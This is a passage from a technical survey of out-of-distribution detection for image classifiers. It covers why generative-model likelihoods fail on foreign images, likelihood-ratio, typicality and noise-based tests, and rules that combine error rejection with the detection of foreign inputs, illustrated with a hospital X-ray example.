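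The gain may be larger on CLIP because CLIP did not learn to classify from the ImageNet labels, so they provide new evidence about its mistakes. EVA and ResNet-50 did learn from those labels, and their mistakes on the training images may be less representative. The neighbour ratio also did better than the margin on ImageNet (4.60 against 4.83) but worse on artistic renditions (1.42 against 0.81), where mistakes on photographs may not predict errors well.

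CLIP's MSP would probably perform better at a lower temperature. Heng and Soh compute CLIP's logits as dot products between image and text vectors. If these vectors have length one, the logits lie between −1 and 1, and softmax gives the 1,000 classes almost equal probabilities. The MSP then ranks inputs roughly by the largest logit minus the average, as it does at a very high temperature. This would explain why the MSP and the maximum logit have the same AURC on ImageNet, 9.08. A lower temperature would bring the MSP closer to the margin, so the table probably overstates the margin's advantage over the MSP.

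To choose a complete system, Heng and Soh compare EVA's best AURC of 3.86 with CLIP's 5.01. But the EVA figure covers only the four sets with all 1,000 classes, while the CLIP figure covers all seven. On the same four sets, CLIP's best is 6.43, which strengthens the case for EVA.

On the Amazon reviews, neither ratio score beat the MSP. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis ratio gave the best result, 13.6, a 2% improvement over the MSP alone.

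Heng and Soh also varied the number of labelled images available for CLIP on ImageNet, where the margin alone has an AURC of 4.83.

| Share of labelled images | Neighbour ratio + margin | Mahalanobis ratio + margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.81 | not applicable |
| 1% | 4.58 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| 100% | 3.98 | 4.13 |

With 1% of the labels, there are about 13 images per class. CLIP classifies about 80% of ImageNet correctly, so it mislabels only two or three images in each class, too few to estimate a mean. The neighbour version pools the mistakes from all classes, which avoids this problem, but with 0.1% of the labels its advantage over the margin is negligible.

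In a further test, Heng and Soh mixed ImageNet with four sets of foreign images. For EVA, the plain Mahalanobis score did slightly better than the margin (6.60 against 6.80, where lower is better), and the Mahalanobis ratio did better still, at 5.70. Adding the margin to the ratio did not help (5.75). For CLIP, the neighbour ratio plus the margin did best, at 8.31 against 9.73 for the margin alone.

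The ratio scores were fitted without foreign images, so their success here depends on how they behave far from the training data. For an image very far from both groups, $u$ and $v$ are almost equal, and the neighbour ratio gives the prediction about even odds of being correct. The Mahalanobis ratio falls without limit as the image moves away if the mistakes vary more than the correct predictions in the direction of the image. If they vary less, the ratio rises without limit, and the detector accepts the image with great confidence.

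## Input density and density ratios from generative models

The density of an input cancels out of the best test for errors, but it matters in the best test for foreign inputs. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of in-distribution inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of the foreign inputs that reach the classifier. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible detector flags an input when the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is above a threshold. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are foreign, Bayes' rule gives

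$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

which rises with the ratio whatever $\alpha$ is. The share of foreign inputs therefore affects the choice of threshold but not the ranking.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's usual X-rays are well-exposed images of adults, 8% are overexposed and 2% are well-exposed images of children. A faulty scanner then starts sending images in which these proportions are 5%, 94% and 1%. A detector that uses only the kind of image and ranks by $p_{\text{in}}$ rejects the images of children first, because they are the rarest among the usual X-rays. This rejects 2% of the usual images and 1% of the faulty scanner's. Rejecting a quarter of the overexposed images instead would also reject 2% of the usual images, but 23.5% of the faulty scanner's.

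### When the density alone is enough

Engineers usually have samples from $p_{\text{in}}$ and none from $p_{\text{out}}$, so many detectors flag any input whose $p_{\text{in}}$ is low. Bishop justified this in 1994 for the case where foreign inputs are spread evenly over a region. There $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is proportional to $1/p_{\text{in}}$ and a threshold on $p_{\text{in}}$ is the optimal test. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the density also has the highest possible AUROC under this assumption.

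The density also gives the best ranking for a non-uniform $p_{\text{out}}$ if the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ falls as $p_{\text{in}}$ rises. This requires $p_{\text{out}}$ to be equal at any two inputs with the same $p_{\text{in}}$. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If foreign inputs follow a Gaussian with the same mean and twice the standard deviation, $p_{\text{out}}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}^{1/4}$. The ratio is then proportional to $p_{\text{in}}^{-3/4}$, so the density is still optimal. If the foreign Gaussian has half the standard deviation instead, the ratio is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}^{3}$, and the density ranks inputs in the reverse of the best order.

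Few foreign images fit the uniform assumption, since an image drawn evenly from all possible images looks like television static.

When the assumption fails, a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution and foreign inputs follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the foreign density to the in-distribution density is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best detector flags the largest values of $x$. A perfect model of $p_{\text{in}}$ flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model with its mean at −2 ranks nearly all inputs by $x$ and reaches 0.921, almost exactly the maximum for these two distributions. Li and colleagues point out that detection approaches its best as the model's mean goes to minus infinity, even though the model's fit to the data becomes infinitely bad.

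A wrong model helps only if its error lowers the density it assigns to foreign inputs relative to in-distribution inputs. When the foreign inputs are centred on −2, the model with its mean at −2 has an AUROC of 0.145, while the perfect model still has 0.855.

### Density depends on the encoding

Suppose a measurement $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so that 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. Another device records $y = x^2$ instead. Since

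$$P(y \le t) = P(x \le \sqrt{t}) = t,$$

$y$ is uniform, so all its values have the same density and the ranking disappears, even though each device's reading determines the other's. If a third device records $x^4$, the ranking reverses, with a density of 50 where $x$ is 0.1 and 0.62 where $x$ is 0.9.

In general, an invertible encoding $f$ changes the density to

$$p_Y(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

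because stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly. With many dimensions, the Jacobian determinant of $f$, which measures how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$, replaces the derivative. Both $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are divided by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If foreign inputs are uniform in $x$, for example, the ratio is $1/(2x)$. In terms of $y$, in-distribution inputs have density 1 and foreign ones $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is again $1/(2x)$. The foreign inputs are no longer uniform, so Bishop's assumption holds for one device and fails for the other.

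*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of encoding should not alter which inputs a detector flags. The paper shows that detection based on density violates this principle in any number of dimensions. Under mild conditions, replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, turns a distribution into a uniform one on a cube, where every input has the same density. Other encodings can give each input any chosen density.

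Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be an encoding in which the foreign inputs are uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's construction, applied to the foreign inputs, provides one under the same conditions. In this encoding $p_{\text{out}}$ is 1, so the density of in-distribution inputs equals the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ in the original encoding. Finding the right encoding is therefore no easier than finding the ratio.

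Ordinary changes in how an image is encoded can also change its density. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. They measured density in *bits per dimension*, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density. The conversion changed this number by between 0.18 and 1.76, depending on the image.

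### High likelihoods for foreign images

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training data and can usually produce new examples. *Normalising flows* such as Glow turn Gaussian noise into images through invertible steps, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density of any image. *Autoregressive* models such as PixelCNN predict each pixel from the ones before it and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. Training raises the average log density of the training images, also called their log-likelihood, so one would expect other images to have lower log-likelihoods.

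In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) reported that a generative model can assign higher density to images from a different dataset than to images from the one it was trained on. According to Dauncey and colleagues, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Fewer bits per dimension mean higher density, so the model assigned higher density to the house numbers. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same with an autoregressive model, whose likelihood had an AUROC of only 9.5%.

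Reversing the score would not solve the problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow on house numbers, and its likelihood detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.0%. House numbers therefore get higher density than CIFAR-10 images whichever of the two datasets the flow is trained on. Dauncey and colleagues replicated the pattern with a flow and with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in steps. They found that the training set had surprisingly little effect on how the models ranked the datasets.

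Likelihoods also performed poorly on bacterial DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a model on ten classes of bacteria, and its likelihoods separated these from classes discovered later with an AUROC of 62.6%. Dependence on the encoding cannot explain this failure, because DNA consists of discrete letters and the model gives a sequence the same probability however one encodes them.

### Competing explanations

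A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how a point can have a high density and still be one that the distribution almost never produces. Take $d = 3072$ dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each. The density is highest at the centre and falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$. But the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the probability of landing at distance $r$ is proportional to

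$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$, or about 55. Nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58. The log density at the centre is $d/2 = 1536$ higher than at a typical draw, yet no draw ever comes near the centre.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that house numbers have high density but lie outside the model's *typical set*, the inputs whose log density is close to the distribution's average. A model almost always generates inputs from this set. As evidence, the paper notes that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated images resembling house numbers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) shows that the failure does not require a deep network. A single Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC of 2% against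 the house numbers in SVHN. But a Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so this result doesn't rule out estimation error as the cause.

A related explanation is that house numbers are simpler images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of data from a distribution $Q$ under a model $p$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -D(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q)$$

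Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $H$ is the entropy, which is low when the data vary little. Foreign data with low entropy can therefore get a higher average log-likelihood than in-distribution data, even if they match the model poorly. In the earlier example, where the foreign Gaussian has half the standard deviation, a perfect model gives an average log-likelihood per coordinate of −1.42 for in-distribution inputs and −1.04 for foreign ones. Over 3,072 coordinates, the difference adds up to 1,152, so practically every foreign input gets a higher likelihood than the in-distribution inputs.

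Ren and colleagues found evidence for this kind of effect in what they call background statistics. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. MNIST's handwritten digits, which have more black background, received higher likelihoods than the clothes. For DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the percentage of letters that were G or C.

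Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead blame estimation error. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary, they assume that foreign images lie where in-distribution images never occur. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, so their high density must be a mistake. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example of such a mistake, in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. This happens, for instance, if the data cluster tightly around −1 and +1.

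These explanations are compatible. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that all MNIST images fit within a set of simple images that occupies $10^{-116}$ of the volume of all possible images. If a model assigned that set a probability of $10^{-50}$, it would never generate a digit, and its fit to the training data would hardly suffer. But the average density in the set would be $10^{66}$ times that of a uniform distribution. An error too small to matter for training can therefore produce a very high density if simple images occupy a small enough volume.

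The explanations make different predictions about a better model. A perfect model would solve the problem if the two kinds of image never overlap, but if they do, it can still rank foreign images higher, as in the Gaussian example.

### Ratios to a background model

Ren and colleagues replace the unknown $p_{\text{out}}$ with a second generative model. They train a model $p$ on the original data. Then they replace randomly chosen pixels or DNA letters, usually 10% to 20% of them, with other values and train a background model $p_0$ of the same design on the corrupted data. The corruption destroys specific patterns but keeps much of the general background. The score is $\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$.

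If an input consists of an independent background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, the score is

$$\log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

The first term nearly vanishes if both models describe the background equally well. The score then depends on how much better the original model predicts the meaningful part. This gave large improvements in AUROC:

| In-distribution | Foreign | Likelihood | Ratio |
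|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

On the DNA data, the ratio also beat the MSP (63.4%), an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5%) and the Mahalanobis distance (52.5%). However, Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other foreign data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

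The likelihood-ratio argument doesn't fully explain this success. Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish original images from corrupted ones. The log odds from a perfect classifier would equal $\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$ up to a constant, so the two methods estimate the same quantity. But on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the classifier had an AUROC of only 45.5%. Performance depends on how each method behaves on images unlike its training data, which the theory does not cover. Dauncey and colleagues add that corrupting pixels with uniform noise makes the score depend on the encoding again, because whether noise is uniform depends on the encoding.

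Serrà and colleagues proposed using an image compressor such as PNG as the background model, which avoids the need for a second network. A compressed file of $c$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-c}$, so adding $c$ to the log-likelihood in bits gives another log ratio. Results for this *complexity correction* conflict. With CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, as the training data, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 100% against SVHN using an autoregressive model, while Bomatter and colleagues measured 7.7% using a flow. The different density models may explain the gap, but whatever the cause, the correction is unsafe to rely on without testing.

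### Typicality, density of states and tests on noise

The typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick and colleagues first compute the average log-likelihood of the training data. The test statistic for a new batch is the absolute difference between the batch's average log-likelihood and this value. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out in-distribution data, aiming for a false alarm rate of about 1%.

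With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. The test fails when inputs from another dataset have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of the batches from CIFAR-100. With Glow trained on portraits, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the portraits, so the test could not separate them. The typical set also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Le Lan and Dinh's conversion to a uniform distribution gives every input the same density, which makes every input perfectly typical.

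*Density of states estimation*, by Morningstar and colleagues (2021), looks for unusual values of several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts (the log density of the noise behind the image and the volume factor). The method fits a one-dimensional density to each statistic on training data, then sums the log densities for a new image. It can therefore catch an image with an ordinary likelihood if the two parts are unusual.

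Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how much training on the new image would change the model. The gradient does not depend on the encoding, because the encoding's volume factor does not involve the parameters. They measure the size of the gradient in each layer and flag images for which the combination of sizes is unusual. This method beat the typicality test for most of the models and dataset pairs they tried.

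Another approach, from Wang and colleagues, is to predict each pixel from the ones before it and test whether the prediction errors are correlated. If the model fits the image well, the errors should be only noise. A version that uses only linear predictions from raw pixels separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 95%. This version has no representation of objects, so success on this widely used pair is no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

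The 2026 method of Bomatter and colleagues runs a flow backwards, from image to noise. If the flow is perfect, an in-distribution image becomes 3,072 values that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The Anderson-Darling statistic compares the distribution of these values with a Gaussian, and the variation in their power spectrum reveals correlations between them. The method ranks each statistic against those of held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher rank as the image's score. It needs no out-of-distribution data and works on single images. The table gives the AUROC for this test and four older scores, with each column using the same flow.

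| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 10.5% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 17.9% |
| Complexity correction | 78.2% | 61.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Typicality | 79.0% | 42.1% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Density of states | 80.2% | 43.2% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| Noise test | 94.6% | 67.1% | 91.0% | 98.6% |

The noise test did best in every column, but its 67.1% for telling portraits from CIFAR-10 images is still poor. The test also wrongly flags some in-distribution images with large areas of plain background, because the flow doesn't turn these areas into proper noise.

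In theory, even a perfect flow, which turns the distribution of in-distribution images into Gaussian noise, can map a foreign image to values that pass both checks. Many different flows would also fit the same data equally well. For example, rotating the noise leaves its Gaussian distribution unchanged but can change both statistics for a given image. The power of the test therefore depends on which flow training finds.

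Image preparation can matter as much as the detection method. DiffPath, a 2024 detector by Heng, Thiery and Soh, measures how an image's path changes as a diffusion model turns it into noise. Bomatter and colleagues report that DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9% when the smaller images were enlarged, which blurred them, and 50.2% when the larger ones were shrunk.

### Densities of a classifier's features

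The Gaussian and nearest-neighbour scores in the previous section estimate density from a classifier's features rather than from pixels. Järve and colleagues tested whether a much more flexible density model would do better on such features. They trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier. They computed the density of a feature vector by following the model's path from the vector to noise, and used the density of the resulting noise as a second score. The table shows the AUROC on near-OOD images.

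| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, density of features | 87.3% | 76.2% | 52.2% |
| Diffusion, density of noise | 89.4% | 75.9% | 59.1% |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 88.1% | 80.9% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities performed almost as well as the best methods. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, they did little better than chance and worse than a single Gaussian. The diffusion model took about 19 hours to train on these features, while the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. They conclude that feature densities are suitable for OOD detection, but their results support this only for the smaller datasets.

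They also conclude from the CIFAR results that better density models are better detectors. Li and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet features. They started with one Gaussian per class and gradually replaced the covariances estimated from the data with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the fit to the in-distribution data steadily worsened while detection steadily improved. They also trained flows of various sizes on portraits and found no consistent link between a flow's fit and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. A better fit to in-distribution data therefore doesn't reliably indicate a better detector, even when the density model uses features instead of pixels.

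## Rejecting likely errors and out-of-distribution inputs with one rule

A hospital's detector has to reject both X-rays that the network is likely to mislabel and images of other kinds that reach it by mistake. A detector can do one of these tasks perfectly and fail completely at the other. The best score for the first task is the probability $\eta(x)$ that the network's label is correct, and the best for the second is the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$.

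*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one measurement $x$, two classes that follow Gaussians, and out-of-distribution inputs that are spread evenly. Suppose the Gaussians have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. In-distribution inputs are then most common at $x = 0$, where the two classes are equally likely. At $x = 4$, in-distribution inputs are about 109 times rarer, but the more likely label is right 99.97% of the time. As $x$ moves away from 0 in either direction, $\eta$ rises and $p_{\text{in}}$ falls, so the two scores rank all inputs in opposite orders.

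In their second example, the foreign inputs belong to a class that was left out of training. Suppose a network is trained only on "healthy" and "pneumonia" images. For one image, the true probabilities are 0.45 for each of these classes and 0.10 for tuberculosis. For another, they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Even a perfectly trained network gives "healthy" and "pneumonia" 0.50 each on both images, because it learns only their relative probabilities. The MSP therefore cannot separate the two images, although tuberculosis is far more likely in the second. In a simulation with four Gaussian classes, one of them left out of training, inputs from the missing class even tended to get higher MSPs than the others.

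The opposite failure occurs because the density ratio contains no information about labels. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared the energy score with the MSP on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using iNaturalist photographs as the foreign images. The energy score was better at separating foreign images from in-distribution ones. But it was no better at separating foreign images from correctly classified ones, and it was worse at separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Its advantage came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. That helps a detector whose only task is to accept everything in-distribution, but a hospital wants to reject misclassified images too.

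### The joint cost and its best rule

Three outcomes cost the hospital something: accepting a wrong prediction for an in-distribution image, rejecting an in-distribution image, and accepting a foreign one. Narasimhan and colleagues add them up with weights:

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{err}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong and accepted}) + c_{\text{rej}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{rejected}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

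$P_{\text{in}}$ is a share of the in-distribution inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ a share of the foreign ones. Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that the label is right if the input is in-distribution. Accepting the prediction for $x$ then adds $c_{\text{err}}(1-\eta(x))\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the cost, and rejecting it adds $c_{\text{rej}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. The best rule rejects whenever accepting would cost more. Dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives

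$$c_{\text{err}}\,(1-\eta(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{rej}}$$

With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ this is Chow's rule, and with $c_{\text{err}} = 0$ it is the likelihood-ratio test for foreign inputs.

For example, suppose we add 200 foreign images, most of them tilted, to the 1,000 X-rays of four kinds from the earlier table. Each accepted mistake and each accepted foreign image has a penalty of 1, and each rejected in-distribution image has a penalty of 0.4. The weights are then $c_{\text{err}} = 1$, $c_{\text{rej}} = 0.4$ and, because there is one foreign image for every five in-distribution images, $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$.

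| Kind | In-distribution | Mistakes | Foreign | $1-\eta$ | $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 420 | 20 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Tilted | 280 | 40 | 126 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 0.59 |
| Faint | 180 | 60 | 36 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Blurred | 120 | 80 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The combined rule accepts only the sharp images, for a total loss of 282. Chow's rule rejects only the blurred images, for a loss of 360, and the out-of-distribution test rejects only the tilted ones, for a loss of 346. Rejecting every image that fails either test gives a loss of 306. The combined rule's loss is 24 lower than that because it also rejects the faint images, which pass both tests but whose two risks together are high enough to justify rejecting them.

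The cost treats every accepted foreign image as a failure. This suits semantic shift, where no listed label is correct, but not covariate shift. Narasimhan and colleagues also tested noisy copies of CIFAR-100 images as the foreign images. One of their detectors roughly halved the joint cost compared with the MSP, but this cost also penalises accepting a noisy image that the network labels correctly.

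### Choosing the weights

Since few hospitals know the three weights but many know how many images their radiologists can read, Narasimhan and colleagues start from a limit on the share of all inputs that the detector may reject. They then adjust one parameter until the rule meets this limit. Rejected foreign images also count towards the limit, so the adjustment changes $c_{\text{out}}$ as well as $c_{\text{rej}}$ and requires an estimate of how common foreign images are.

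Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid that estimate by requiring the detector to accept at least a share $t$ of the in-distribution inputs. They minimise a weighted average of the selective risk on these inputs, with weight $1-w$, and the share of foreign inputs accepted, with weight $w$. The best detector thresholds

$$(1-\eta(x)) + \frac{w\,t}{1-w}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

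If we plot each input by its chance of error and its density ratio, a straight line separates the accepted inputs from the rejected ones. The factor $t$ appears because selective risk is an average over the accepted in-distribution inputs. When the detector accepts fewer of them, each mistake raises the average more, so the density ratio gets less weight. With equal weights and $t = 0.9$, the density ratio is multiplied by 0.9. This holds for any fixed classifier, but inputs exactly on the line may have to be accepted or rejected at random.

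### Estimating the rule, and an earlier heuristic

A *plug-in* rule replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues use the MSP for $\eta(x)$ and $1/s(x)$ for the density ratio, where $s$ is an existing score for detecting foreign inputs. The second substitution is risky because the sum can rank inputs badly if $s$ is on the wrong scale, even if $s$ alone orders them perfectly.

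Their second version estimates the ratio from data. It trains a model to distinguish in-distribution images from an unlabelled sample of what the deployed system receives. If a fraction $\pi$ of that sample is in-distribution and $p_{\text{mix}}$ is its density, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - \pi\right)$$

To estimate $\pi$, they use images that are certainly not foreign. There $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero, so $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$ equals $\pi$.

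Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a way of combining two scores, called SIRC, before anyone had derived the best rule for this problem. With the MSP as the main score and $s_2$ as a score for foreign inputs, it is

$$-(1-\text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b\,(s_2 - a)}\right)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $s_2$ on in-distribution data, and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. For an image with an average $s_2$, the second bracket is 1.05, so SIRC ranks such images by the MSP. If an image's $s_2$ is five standard deviations below the average, the bracket is 8.4. With an MSP of 0.95, that image gets the same score as one with an average $s_2$ and an MSP of 0.60.

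SIRC multiplies the two parts, so an out-of-distribution image with an MSP of 1 gets the highest possible score no matter how unusual its features are. The optimal rule adds them instead, so it rejects any input with a large enough density ratio.

Franc and colleagues compared the two combinations on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives, in percent, the area under the curve of their joint risk, with equal weights, against the share of in-distribution images accepted. Lower values are better. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets. The rows for existing scores show the best result in each column. The learned ratio comes from an unlabelled mixture of images, half of them out-of-distribution.

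| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| SIRC, existing scores | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Weighted sum, existing scores | 17.4 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| SIRC, learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Weighted sum, learned ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The weighted sum is far better than SIRC when it has a good estimate of the ratio. With existing scores, SIRC does slightly better on both near-OOD sets. Much of the difference with a learned ratio also comes from SIRC's default settings. In another experiment, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from a clean foreign sample and tuned both combinations on the test set. The gap on SSB-Hard shrank from 7.1 points to 0.7, and SIRC was marginally ahead on NINCO. The large gains also depended on training images from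 the same foreign dataset as the test images, which a hospital may not have. (The same paper proves that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone.)

In experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, the plug-in rule's performance depended heavily on its second score. For an ImageNet classifier, using the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data gave the best result on five of eight foreign sets, while using the vector's length was worse than the plain MSP on all eight. The benefit also depended on how common foreign images were. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers from SVHN as the foreign images, their best rule lowered the area under the joint risk curve from 0.307 to 0.205 when half the test images were foreign, but only from 0.063 to 0.062 when 1% were.

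### Two scores with two thresholds

A simpler design gives each score its own threshold and accepts a prediction only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose two measures for such detectors in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. *DS-F1* (DS stands for double scoring) is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution and correctly classified, and recall is the number of those inputs divided by the number of all in-distribution inputs. *DS-AURC* is the area under the curve of the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of in-distribution coverage, where accepted out-of-distribution inputs count as errors.

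They used the MSP as one score and tried many others as the second. The table compares the DS-F1 of the MSP alone with that of the best pair.

| Network and training data | Near OOD, MSP | Near OOD, best pair | Far OOD, MSP | Far OOD, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 70.6 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 79.6 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 75.4 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 85.3 |

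Li and colleagues conclude that a second score clearly helps with far-OOD images but helps only marginally with near-OOD ones. The first two networks fit this description, but DINOv3, the most accurate of the three, gained more on near-OOD images. Measured by DS-AURC, however, all three networks gained more on far-OOD images. For ResNet-18, the best pair of scores lowered DS-AURC by 15% on far-OOD images and 3% on near-OOD ones.

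These gains overstate what a hospital would get. DS-F1 can never be lower than the F1 of either score alone, because a low enough threshold on the other score makes the rule ignore it. DS-F1 also chooses both thresholds using the true labels of the test data. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and applied them to handwritten digits. The pair reached an F1 of 26.0, against 24.9 for the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9 for the pair and 30.3 for that single score, so choosing the threshold well mattered more than adding a second score.

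Two separate thresholds cannot reproduce the optimal line either. Under the weights in the X-ray example, the best rule accepts an image with a 35% chance of error and a density ratio of 0.1 (a weighted sum of 0.37) and one with a 5% chance of error and a ratio of 1.7 (0.39). It rejects an image with a 30% chance of error and a ratio of 1.5 (0.60). Any pair of thresholds that accepts the first two images must also accept the third, because its chance of error is lower than the first image's and its ratio is lower than the second's.

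### Choosing a method for a purpose

Hospitals often choose a method by its published results on OOD detection. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to finding the inputs with the highest regret, which is the part of the expected loss that the best possible classifier would avoid. Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities, so they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

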